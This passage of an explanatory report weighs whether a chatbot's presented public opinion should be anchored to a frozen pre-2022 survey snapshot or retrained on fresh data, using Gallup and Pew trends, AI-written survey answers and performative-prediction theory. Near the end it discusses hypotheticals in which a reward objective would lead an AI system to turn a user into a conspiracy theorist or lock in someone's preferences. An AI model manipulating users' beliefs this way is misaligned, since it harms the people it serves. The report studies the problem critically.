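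- Taking half the machine-written text from a different model slowed the growth. When only a fifth came from the model itself, bias stopped climbing after the first generation, though it stayed above its starting level (67.4% after three generations, up from 60.5%).
- Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation, produced no increase in bias. The researchers had ranked the answers only by how well they read.

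The simple model's case for freezing depends on repeated training adding a political bias every time, and the last result suggests that it need not. But these runs were preliminary and included no human raters whose opinions had changed. If raters had preferred answers that matched views they had picked up from the previous model, ranking answers by their choices could have brought the bias back.

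### Which parts of the loop researchers have measured

| Link | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A model changes its users' opinions | Measured in large randomised experiments, mostly with models deliberately biased or told to persuade |
| The change lasts | Measured for up to ten months after one conversation, but not after years of ordinary use |
| Changed opinions enter surveys, ratings and posts | Measured for surveys that follow an experiment; not traced into a developer's data |
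| Human judgments change a model | Measured for an image classifier; for political opinions, real training with simulated raters |
| Influence and retraining reinforce each other over many rounds | Simulated only, apart from the ambiguous trends in WildChat |

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, likewise say that no one has studied the closed loop, in which people's increasingly uniform output trains the next model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test it by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Either method would give a better estimate of *k* from ordinary use. To measure the whole loop, a company would also have to train a separate model on each group's data and check whether the models differed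 in the expected direction.

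## What counts as a pre-deployment snapshot

A developer who freezes the reference distribution has to choose a date for it, and "before deployment" is ambiguous. It can mean before the release of the version now in training, before the release of the company's first model, or before any chatbot was in wide use. The last of these puts the cutoff at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how much the choice of snapshot can matter. Suppose 50% of the public would favour a policy if there were no chatbots, and nothing else changes opinion. From late 2022, company A's chatbot presents support as 60% with an influence strength of 0.2, which raises observed opinion to 52%. In 2024, company B releases its first model, which presents support as 70% with an influence strength of 0.1. Observed opinion rises to 54%. Company B now needs a snapshot for its second model.

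| Date of company B's snapshot | Support recorded | Points due to A's chatbot | Points due to B's first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before B's second model | 54% | 2 | 2 |
| Just before B's first model | 52% | 2 | 0 |
| Before any widely used chatbot | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A snapshot taken just before company B deploys its second model includes two points that its first model added, the kind of influence the snapshot was meant to exclude. Freezing that snapshot would preserve those points indefinitely, as it would the error in a bad survey. If company B instead takes a new snapshot before every version, it is in effect retraining on current opinion.

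If company A released a language model before company B did, data collected between the two releases are still influenced by A's model. This hardly matters for OpenAI, because ChatGPT began the wide use of chatbots. A company that released its first model in 2025 would need data from more than two years before that release to avoid ChatGPT's influence.

### What surveys, web text and ratings record

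| Source | What it measures | Whom it misses | How well its date is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | US adults' answers to set questions, some repeated for decades | People who don't respond | To within months |
| World Values Survey | Adults' answers about values, country by country | Non-respondents; small groups within each national sample | To within a few years for a whole wave |
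| Pew's surveys | US adults' answers to set questions | Non-respondents; people who read neither English nor Spanish | To the day |
| Web text | What people choose to publish | People who write little online | Often only the latest possible date |
| Preference ratings | Which of several model replies a rater prefers | Everyone who isn't a rater | To the day, if the company keeps records |

The three surveys draw random samples, so people cannot sign themselves up. Pew Research Center's *2022 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2022) describes one of the last from before ChatGPT, with fieldwork from 23 May to 6 September 2022. Pew chose postal addresses at random and received 4,043 responses, just over half of them on paper. The response rate was 29%, so even a survey with an ideal date depends on weighting to compensate for the majority who did not respond.

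NORC at the University of Chicago, which has run the General Social Survey since 1972, collected the 2024 round between April and December of that year. Those data predate a model released in 2026, but were collected well after people began using chatbots. Older rounds avoid the influence of chatbots but are difficult to compare with recent ones. NORC advises users to warn readers that apparent changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may partly reflect new survey methods adopted during the pandemic. A developer who found a difference between the 2018 and 2024 results could not be sure that opinion had changed, or safely attribute the difference to chatbots.

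The World Values Survey covers many more countries. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) dates the survey's seventh wave to 2017–2020 and gives a minimum target of 1,000 respondents per country. A snapshot built from that wave would therefore combine countries surveyed at different times, some before the pandemic and some possibly during it.

Web text is much more plentiful, but it gives more weight to people who write more, so someone who posts every day counts for more than a thousand people who never post. Ivetta and colleagues note that it may overrepresent English-speaking, Western and urban populations, and underrepresent rural people, people on low incomes and people who are rarely online. An archive collected in early 2022 cannot contain anything ChatGPT wrote, but it may include forum posts from both 2009 and 2021, which makes it a poor record of what people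 thought in a particular year.

Preference ratings are the weakest candidate. Raters need model replies to compare, so no ratings predate language models, although a company can collect some before its first public release. The ratings also don't measure opinion, since a person may prefer the clearer of two replies even if they disagree with it.

For a 2022 snapshot, a small survey from that year is preferable to asking a current model how the public would have answered. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Ivetta and colleagues had six models play the parts of people from four countries and compared the results with World Values Survey answers. In more than 86% of cases, the average of just 16 randomly drawn real respondents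 was closer to the true average than the simulated data were. Newer models that state percentages directly may do better, but a model's reconstruction of 2022 would also contain whatever bias the snapshot was supposed to correct.

### Answers that a chatbot wrote

AI can affect survey data collected after 2022 in two ways. A respondent may have a chatbot write the answer, or may answer sincerely after chatbots have changed what they think. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different categories. It separates people who get AI help with part of a study from people who hand the whole study to an AI agent. It uses "spillover" for changes in behaviour that come from past experience of language models, or from expecting to meet one, even when none is involved.

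Published estimates of AI-written answers range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things in different places.

The best-known figure comes from Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero, who surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Asked whether they used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, 34% said they did. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) and many others cite this figure. It is a share of people, so it doesn't mean that a chatbot wrote a third of all answers. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a quarter used the models sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. The most common reason was wanting help to express their thoughts.

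Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the same people's records of 712,930 Prolific submissions, made between December 2022 and February 2026. Of these participants, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one submission, but only 1% of the submissions involved such help. The average participant had made about 1,750 submissions, so someone who used ChatGPT for just one counted toward the 68% but barely affected the 1%. 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

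Self-reports probably understate how many people have used AI on a study. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that 11% admitted ever doing so, or 14% with a method that hides individual answers. About 63% of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the group whose donated chat histories the researchers observed, the share for the whole sample would be at least 43%. That group may not be typical, and many respondents may have forgotten a single use years ago. The 1% figure could also be too low, because most of the donors used other AI services that the researchers could not see.

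The Prolific preprint of April 2026, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, measured something narrower, AI agents that complete a survey by themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Many of the flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The preprint's abstract separately reports signs of people using language models to improve their answers, so the preprint's low figure doesn't contradict the 34%.

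Prolific funded that study, built the detector and employs two of the authors, and the participants had high approval ratings. In a pilot, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that outside researchers can't test the detector. In 2025, Westwood had shown that an AI agent could complete surveys coherently while evading standard checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) respond in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks devices and past behaviour. Gordon is one of those colleagues, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. Westwood's result doesn't measure how often people use agents to complete surveys.

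*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* also tried to count agents and got much higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to expose AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The choice of platforms may explain much of the disagreement. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and looked for copied questions, pasted answers and admitted AI use. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

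All these figures come from *opt-in* samples, whose members sign themselves up. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew Research Center, explains in a Pew Q&A on threats to polling why the center's own panel is less exposed. Pew recruits people by post from randomly chosen home addresses, and each person has a single account. They take fewer than two surveys a month on average, at about $11 per survey. Kennedy estimates that someone with five automated accounts on opt-in sites might earn $30,000 a month, compared with $22 for cheating on Pew's panel.

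That is a convincing argument against large-scale fraud. It applies less to an honest panelist who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar question and then adopts its answer, and Kennedy concedes that panelists could use AI. Pew also has an interest in defending its methods, but there is an independent reason to avoid opt-in samples for a snapshot. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested an opt-in sample of 11,114 US respondents in November 2024. Only 1% gave a written answer that looked AI-generated, but 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

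Even the 1% is uncertain. Mercer warns that subtler AI answers may have gone unnoticed. Pew Research Center also used GPT-4o to sort most of the answers. Pew added the "probable AI" category only after people had coded the answers used to check the sorting, so nobody measured how accurately GPT-4o recognised probable AI answers.

### Why only one kind can be filtered out

Researchers can try to screen out AI-written answers by recording keystrokes, blocking pasted text or excluding suspicious accounts. When de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues removed suspicious responses from four surveys (*The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, 2026), the multiple-choice results stayed mostly the same, while the findings from written answers changed more. This is mildly reassuring for opinion calibration, which relies on multiple-choice questions.

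But AI help is also harder to detect in multiple-choice answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended questions. Detectors that examine the text itself are no substitute because, as *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* notes, they are meant for long passages.

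A sincere answer from someone whom AI has influenced is different, because it is a valid answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about school spending in March, comes to see it as a top priority, and says so in a poll in June. She wrote the answer herself and means it, so a good quality check should accept it. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release, so contact with language models can influence people's words even when they speak for themselves.

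This second kind of contamination could easily be the larger one. Suppose 50% of people would favour a policy without AI, and chatbots present support as 80%. If chatbots write 1% of the survey's answers, the result is 50.3%. If every answer is sincere but chatbots have an influence strength of 0.1, the result is 53%. AI-written answers shift the result as much as an influence strength equal to their share of the data. Removing the AI-written answers would correct the 0.3-point shift but not the 3-point one.

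Excluding everyone who uses chatbots wouldn't solve the problem. It would have removed well over half of Sehgal and colleagues' 2,500 workers, and the rest would still have friends, colleagues and newspapers that chatbots had influenced. A developer who knew the influence strength and the presented opinion could subtract the effect instead, but a wrong estimate of the strength would leave an error. In the example, using the correct strength of 0.1 gives the original 50%, while using 0.05 gives 51.6%.

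### What had already shaped opinion by 2022

The surest way to avoid both kinds of contamination is to use a survey that ended before November 2022. Even such a survey would still reflect some influence from machine learning, because social media companies had by then spent years using *recommender systems*, which predict what each user will engage with and choose posts accordingly. These systems learn from the behaviour they help to produce. If real platforms made people's views more alike, as in Wu and colleagues' model, anyone using a snapshot from 2022 could mistake the narrower range of opinion for the public's natural range.

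Newspapers and television were influencing people long before language models were. The wording of a survey also affects the answers. The General Social Survey asks some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor", and far more of the second group say the country spends too little. Neither wording measures the opinion people would have held if nobody had asked them.

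*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) asks when AI's role in people's answers should stop counting as contamination and become part of the normal human baseline. Anyone who includes television in that baseline but excludes chatbots needs a reason for treating them differently.

A developer has a reason to use the old survey even if it isn't pure, because a model cannot have changed the results of a survey that ended before the model existed. In the terms of performative prediction, the snapshot stays the same whichever parameters θ the developer deploys, while the results of a new survey depend on θ. The developer can therefore defend the claim that the snapshot is *independent of the model being trained*. The snapshot may contain the effects of television, recommender systems and badly worded questions, but training against it can't feed the model's own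 effects back into it.

Successive versions of a company's model share training data and methods, and are likely to share biases as well, which supports using a snapshot from before the company's first model. There is a similar but weaker case for going back to 2022, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found similarities between different families of models. If company A's chatbot has already moved the public in the direction company B's model leans, a snapshot from 2024 will understate that lean.

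A snapshot can also lose its independence after the survey is over. Suppose a developer compares a finished model with several surveys from before 2022, each worded slightly differently, and adopts the one the model matches best as the reference. Every survey is older than the model, but the choice of reference now depends on the model's answers. To prevent this, the developer has to choose the survey and the questions before seeing those answers.

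## How a snapshot goes out of date

A survey that ended before November 2022 cannot reflect ChatGPT's influence, but by the end of 2026 it is more than four years old. In that time, American opinion has barely moved on some questions but has swung by 20 points or more on others, far exceeding the few points of influence a developer would hope to exclude.

### Three issues in points per year

Gallup has asked Americans some questions in much the same words for decades. Gallup (2026) lists the results on same-sex marriage since 1996, and another release from the same poll, Gallup (2026), lists those on abortion since 1975. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) covers immigration since 1965. Each rate in the table is the total change divided by the number of years.

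| View | Period | Share holding it | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 2009–2018 | 40% to 67% | +3.0 |
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 2023–2026 | 71% to 65% | −2.0 |
| Abortion should be legal under any circumstances | 1975–2026 | 21% to 33% | +0.2 |
| Immigration should decrease | 2020–2024 | 28% to 55% | +6.8 |
| Immigration should decrease | 2024–2026 | 55% to 29% | −13.0 |

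Support for same-sex marriage rose quickly for two decades. The recent fall, from 71% to 65%, is less certain. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin on a comparison between two such polls is nearly 6 points, and the fall barely exceeds it. Fortune (2026) reports that the views of Democrats and independents are largely stable, but only 37% of Republicans now think these marriages should be legal.

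On abortion, the average of 0.2 points a year doesn't show how much the share fell before recovering. It went from 33% in early 1995 to 21% in July 2009, and is now back at 33%. A snapshot from 2009 would therefore be 12 points too low today, while the older one from 1995 would be correct.

The immigration figures show even more clearly that a snapshot's age can be a poor guide to its accuracy. A 2020 snapshot would be within 1 point of the 2026 figure, while a 2024 snapshot would be off by 26. According to Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, the sharpest recent swings were among Republicans, 88% of whom wanted less immigration in 2024, compared with 48% in 2026. Gallup suggests that falling illegal immigration and a change of president probably contributed.

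The question's wording may contribute too. Gallup asks whether immigration should be higher or lower than its present level, so people who want the same number of immigrants every year would change their answer whenever the actual number changed. On questions like this, a snapshot can go out of date without anyone's preferences changing.

### Opinions about AI

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and had reached 52% by August 2023. It was 37% in November 2021, in the only earlier survey in the series, which used a longer question that described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. A model anchored to the 2021 survey would understate the 2026 figure by 15 points.

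It is hard to decide whether a snapshot should exclude this change. The simple model separates unassisted opinion from the influence of what a chatbot presents, but without chatbots people would be judging a different technology. Someone who loses work to a chatbot and starts to worry about AI has learned something about the world, even if no chatbot argued that they should worry.

Most of the early rise was probably a reaction of this kind or to the news. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes earlier results showing that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023. Their conversations with it could directly account for a 14-point rise only if more than three-quarters of those users had switched to "more concerned".

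By February 2026, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 49% used some chatbot, although Pew had changed the wording of both questions. If influence grows in proportion to the number of users, the direct influence on a survey from mid-2023 would be less than half that on a survey from early 2026. A developer who had moved the cutoff from December 2022 to August 2023 would have accepted a little more contamination, but their figure for concern about AI would have been right for 2026 instead of 14 points too low. However, nobody could have known in 2023 that the national figure would stay level after that.

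The opinions of particular groups may change even when the national figure does not. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the national figures on concern about AI down by age. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A model trained on 2023 data to answer for named groups would be out of date for both, while its national figure would still look accurate.

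A snapshot can also get the order of groups wrong. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose only from 62% in 2024 to 67%. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. A model anchored to the 2024 results would present Republicans as the more doubtful party.

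Some questions have no earlier answers. In Pew's February 2026 results, 63% think AI is advancing too quickly and 60% read AI summaries above search results, but there are no earlier figures for either. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI handling healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about its effect on patients. A developer with a 2022 snapshot can leave the new questions unanchored, in which case recent text and ratings will shape the answers. Alternatively, the developer can estimate answers from older questions, but no survey from early 2022 recorded what people thought of products that did not yet exist.

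### Drift in the simple model

Let *g* be the *drift*, the change in unassisted opinion from one round of training to the next. It is positive if support for the policy is rising and negative if support is falling. If unassisted opinion was *s* when the developer took the snapshot, it is *s* + *gt* after *t* rounds, while the frozen model still presents *s* + *b*. The model is therefore wrong by *b* − *gt*, and it moves observed opinion away from current unassisted opinion by

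k(b − gt)

A retrained model follows the drift, but one round late, because it learns from a survey taken while the previous version was in use. In each round, its error becomes *k* times the old error, plus *b*, minus *g*. The error settles at (*b* − *g*)/(1 − *k*), which moves observed opinion by

k(b − g) / (1 − k)

Suppose training adds 4 points of support each round (*b* = 4) while unassisted support falls by 1 point (*g* = −1). The frozen model starts 4 points too high, and its error grows by 1 point each round as unassisted support falls, reaching 7 points after three rounds. The table shows how far observed opinion is above unassisted opinion under each policy. These are calculations from the simple model, not published results.

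| Rounds since the snapshot | Frozen, *k* = 0.3 | Retrained, *k* = 0.3 | Frozen, *k* = 0.6 | Retrained, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |

Freezing becomes worse than retraining after about 3 rounds if *k* is 0.3, and after about 8.5 rounds if *k* is 0.6. The snapshot stays useful longer when influence is strong because retraining then compounds more of the training bias.

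How many years a snapshot stays useful depends on the issue. For a company that retrains three times a year, support for same-sex marriage changed by about 1 point per round between 2009 and 2018, and at that rate a snapshot would be useful for one to three years. Opinion on abortion has changed by a long-run average of about 0.08 points per round. At that rate, again assuming opinion moves against the bias, a snapshot would last nearly eight years at *k* = 0.3 and about 26 years at *k* = 0.6.

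If opinion drifts in the same direction as the model's bias, the frozen model's figure at first becomes more accurate as the snapshot ages. With *g* = +1, the public moves towards the model's exaggerated figure and reaches it after four rounds, when the displacement is zero. After that, the model's figure is too low and holds opinion back. Its displacement exceeds the retrained model's after about 8 rounds at *k* = 0.3 and 11.5 at *k* = 0.6. A developer can't plan on the early improvement, because that would require knowing which way opinion will drift.

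When the model has weak influence, the snapshot loses its advantage even sooner, but the effect on the public is small. At *k* = 0.1 and *g* = −1, freezing is worse than retraining after less than two rounds, but after ten rounds it displaces opinion by only 1.4 points, compared with about 0.6 under retraining. By then the frozen model's figure is 14 points too high. The main harm from an old snapshot in a weakly influential model is therefore that it misinforms users about what other people think.

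### Retraining towards a moving target

*Partially Performative Prediction* adds outside change to the theory of performative prediction. In round *t*, the data come from the mixture

D(t, θ) = (1 − α(t)) × D(θ) + α(t) × P(t)

As before, D(θ) is the public's response to the model. P(t) is data that the model does not affect but that may change for other reasons, and α(t) is the share of the mixture that comes from P(t), from 0 to 1. Setting α = 0 gives the original theory, and at α = 1 the model has no influence on the mixture.

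Because P(t) can move, there may be no single stable model for retraining to reach. Lee and Zrnic therefore define a stable model for each round, the one that retraining would leave unchanged if outside conditions stopped moving. They prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by at most

(1 − α(t)) × ρ

Here ρ is εβ/γ, the factor from the original convergence theorem. Data that the model can't affect make retraining more stable. If they make up half the mixture, retraining converges when ρ is below 2, instead of below 1.

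The next round's stable model may be somewhere else, however. To measure the cost of chasing it, Lee and Zrnic take the performative risk of each model the developer deploys, subtract that of the round's stable model, and add up the differences. The total is at most

*L* / (1 − *q*) × (starting distance + total movement of the stable models)

The number *q* is the largest value of (1 − α(t)) × ρ and must be below 1, and *L* limits how quickly the risk can change with the parameters. The movement term depends on how far P(t) shifts between rounds, weighted by α(t), and on changes in α(t). The bound grows as long as outside opinion keeps moving, and stops growing if opinion and the mixture both stay constant.

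The simple model without training bias is a special case, with α equal to 1 − *k* and ρ equal to 1. The stable model in each round is the one that presents current unassisted opinion. If opinion drifts by *g* points per round, a retrained model ends up *g*/(1 − *k*) points behind the stable one. For a drift of 1 point, that is 1.4 points at *k* = 0.3 and 2.5 at *k* = 0.6. The paper does not analyse a frozen model, but in the same setting it would be *gt* points behind after *t* rounds, and the gap would keep growing without limit as long as the drift continued.

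The bound counts every movement in opinion, including those that later reverse. In Gallup's June and July polls from 2016 to 2026, the year-to-year changes in the share wanting less immigration added up to 75 points (some of it sampling error), but the share ended only 9 points below where it began. Retraining has to follow all of these changes, always one round late, while the error of a frozen reference depends only on how far current opinion is from the snapshot.

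Lee and Zrnic also ran simulations with a credit-scoring dataset of 30,000 people. Simulated applicants changed some of their details to improve their predicted scores, while a second group, the outside source, did not react to the model. When the second group's characteristics jumped at random every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share of the data shrank, but when they were fixed, it did better the longer the share stayed large. Likewise, opinions that people form independently of a model should help stabilize it through retraining if those opinions are steady, and may destabilize it if they fluctuate.

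Another algorithm in the paper finds performatively optimal models by deploying two slightly different models at once, for instance to two halves of a population. A developer could use the same design to distinguish drift from influence, because outside events affect both halves. If one half's model presents 45% and the other's presents 55%, and polls then show 50% and 51%, *k* is 0.1, however unassisted opinion changed in the meantime. The estimate would be too low if people in the two halves talked to each other.

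### Value-lock, and the case for fresh data

A snapshot free of a model's influence may still do social harm. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that social movements deliberately use language to unsettle dominant narratives and draw attention to perspectives those narratives leave out, creating new norms and ways of speaking in the process. Technology that relies on a language model risks *value-lock*, reinforcing older, less inclusive understandings after a movement has begun to change them.

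They feared a side effect of training text in general. A frozen reference would produce the same effect deliberately, on opinion questions. In the simple model, observed opinion moves by only (1 − *k*)*g* per round while a frozen model is in use, instead of the full *g*. Suppose a widely used model had presented the 1996 figure of 27% support for same-sex marriage ever since. With *k* at 0.1, the 2022 poll would have found about 67% support instead of 71%. With *k* at 0.6, it would have found about 45%, short of a majority.

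This may understate the loss, because it assumes that the model did not affect opinions formed without its help. People often change their minds because friends or relatives have, and those whom the model held back from changing their minds would have been less likely to persuade others.

A snapshot can also preserve old language. Until 2005, Gallup's main question asked about marriages "between homosexuals"; it now asks about "same-sex couples". In May 2006, Gallup tried both wordings on separate half-samples and found 39% support with the old wording and 42% with the new, a difference small enough to be chance. The figures may still hold after such a change, but a model trained on the old questions would also learn the old terms.

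The value-lock objection is partly about the age of the data and partly about which views old data favour, but older data can be more accepting than newer data. In Gallup's series on whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, the share saying it is fell from 46% in 2021, when the series began, to 38% in 2026. A 2021 snapshot would preserve the more accepting distribution. Anyone who objects to all locks on public opinion should object to that one too. Someone mainly worried about exclusion might welcome it, but would then be choosing a reference for its content and not for its independence from the model. Fresh surveys do not fully answer the objection, since a movement usually starts as a small minority and pollsters may not ask about its cause until it has grown.

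Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALPHA* that models meant to match the public need large, "continuously refreshed datasets" to capture how varied people's values are and how they change. Surveys are small and expensive, and response rates have been falling, so they used advertising data instead. They took about 1.5 million ads from Meta's public library and built 50 million training examples from records of which ages, genders and US states saw each ad. States with similar advertising records also tended to have similar survey answers (a correlation of 0.87), as did groups defined by age and gender (0.65).

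Training on these examples improved the match with surveys from March to August 2023, a period the base models' original training text did not cover. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 84.7 out of 100, compared with 83.0 for the ordinary chat version of the same model. The researchers held back only ads published after June 2023, so the training ads may overlap with the survey period. If so, part of the gain may come from newer data rather than better prediction, which would support refreshing the data.

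But advertising data are also the kind most exposed to the feedback loop. Advertisers choose whom to target, and Meta's systems help decide who sees each ad by predicting how people will react. If a developer continuously updated a dataset from these records, the dataset would include the effects of those predictions and any changes chatbots had caused in people's interests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that behaviour can be used as a substitute for opinion, but they don't show that either is free of a model's influence.

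Their work also suggests a less drastic use of old surveys. They asked models to answer as people would have in particular years of the General Social Survey. Their largest model scored 81.3 on this test, compared with 77.2 for the ordinary chat version. A model that can associate opinions with dates could tell users that a figure is from 2022.

### Replacing the snapshot on a schedule

A defender of snapshots can accept much of the value-lock objection but reply that a snapshot need not be permanent. The developer could publish the date of the reference distribution and replace the distribution at fixed intervals. No developer appears to have published such a schedule for a language model, but pollsters have comparable routines. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the exact dates, response rates and margin of error of a November 2026 survey,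 and reports that the panel has added a new national sample about once a year since 2014. Gallup has asked its question about immigration levels at least annually since 1999.

Disclosing the date of a figure helps when a user asks about public opinion. "In 2022, 71% of Americans supported same-sex marriage" will still be true in 2030. Disclosure helps much less when the poll percentages determine which opinion the model expresses, because the user then sees the answer but not the dated figure behind it.

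The next table applies three schedules to Gallup's annual polls, leaving out any influence from models. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the reference and each year's poll from 2017 to 2026. The middle column uses the 2016 poll until 2021 and the 2021 poll after that.

| View | 2016 snapshot throughout | New snapshot after five years | Previous year's poll |
|---|---|---|---|
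| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Abortion should be legal under any circumstances | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Immigration should decrease | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Replacing the snapshot every year has a clear advantage only on same-sex marriage. On abortion, much of the change between one poll and the next is sampling error, so a new snapshot mostly replaces one random error with another. On immigration, no schedule does well, and the 2025 result differed from the previous year's by 25 points. A different starting year would change these averages, but they are a reason to set the interval separately for each question. For opinions about AI in 2023, even a one-year interval would have been too long.

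A later snapshot also includes any influence the model has had on public opinion by then, so if the model keeps making the same error, a series of snapshots compounds it just as ordinary retraining does. Replacing the snapshot every five years instead of every year slows the compounding but does not prevent it.

The direction of a change in opinion can help a developer decide whether it is safe to replace the snapshot. In the simple model, influence always pulls opinion towards what the language model presents. If the snapshot says 50%, the language model presents 54% and a new survey finds 40%, the language model cannot have caused the fall, and keeping the old snapshot would only hold back the change in opinion. If the new survey finds 53%, the language model may have caused some of the rise, but no more than 1.2 points at *k* = 0.3. The developer would have to settle the rule for such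 cases before seeing the results, as with the choice of the first snapshot.

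## Whose opinion counts after a model has changed it

A developer who keeps using a survey from before deployment as the reference for public opinion gives people's earlier views more authority than their current ones. If the developer only wants to estimate opinion formed without the model, this is justified because the older survey is better evidence, since the model could not have affected it. But a chatbot trained on the survey's results presents the earlier public's views to millions of people today, and the developer needs a separate justification for that.

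### Bob before and after

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the same problem for a single user. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a system that acts in steps. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function is normally fixed. In their *dynamic-reward* version, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs, emotions), which the system's actions can change. The same step can therefore have several scores, depending on which version of the person judges it.

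In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. Bob initially dislikes it, giving 10 points to a step without it and −100 to a step with it, even if he imagines having become a believer by then. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to a step with it and −100 to a step without it. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original state.

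Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone scores 100 by his original preferences and −1,000 by a conspiracy theorist's. Showing him the content every time scores −1,000 and +1,000. No policy is best by both standards, so the developer has to choose whose preferences count:

- If Bob's initial preferences judge every step, the system should leave him alone.
- If Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that moment, the first exposure costs 100 points and the other nine earn 100 each. The total is 800, against 100 for leaving him alone, so the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. This pays off whenever there are at least three steps.
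- If the standard is the preferences Bob would have developed without the system, the system should again leave him alone, because he would have stayed as he was.

In opinion calibration, a frozen snapshot corresponds to people's initial preferences, and retraining on new surveys corresponds roughly to their preferences at each moment. Unassisted opinion corresponds to the preferences they would have had without the system. A snapshot matches unassisted opinion only until outside events change people's minds.

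### Reward lock-in and the eight objectives

Using Bob's initial preferences gives an appealing answer here because he happens to start out disliking the content. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the same objective favours showing him the content forever. If he then loses interest by chance, the objective favours drawing him back in, regardless of what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again may not solve the problem, because by then he may only ask for more of the same content.

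Another of their examples shows that relying on initial preferences does not even remove the incentive to change people. Derek wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. If his initial preference is the standard, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

The table lists all eight objectives they compare.

| Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob | Main flaw |
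|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Lock-in; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Those he has at each moment | Convert him | Rewards turning people into versions that give higher scores |
| Those he ends up with | Convert him, even if there is only one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Rules out helping people improve on that course; still pushes Derek |
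| Those he has at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Can favour clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Those of one version that the developer considers right | Depends on the version | The developer has to pick the version |
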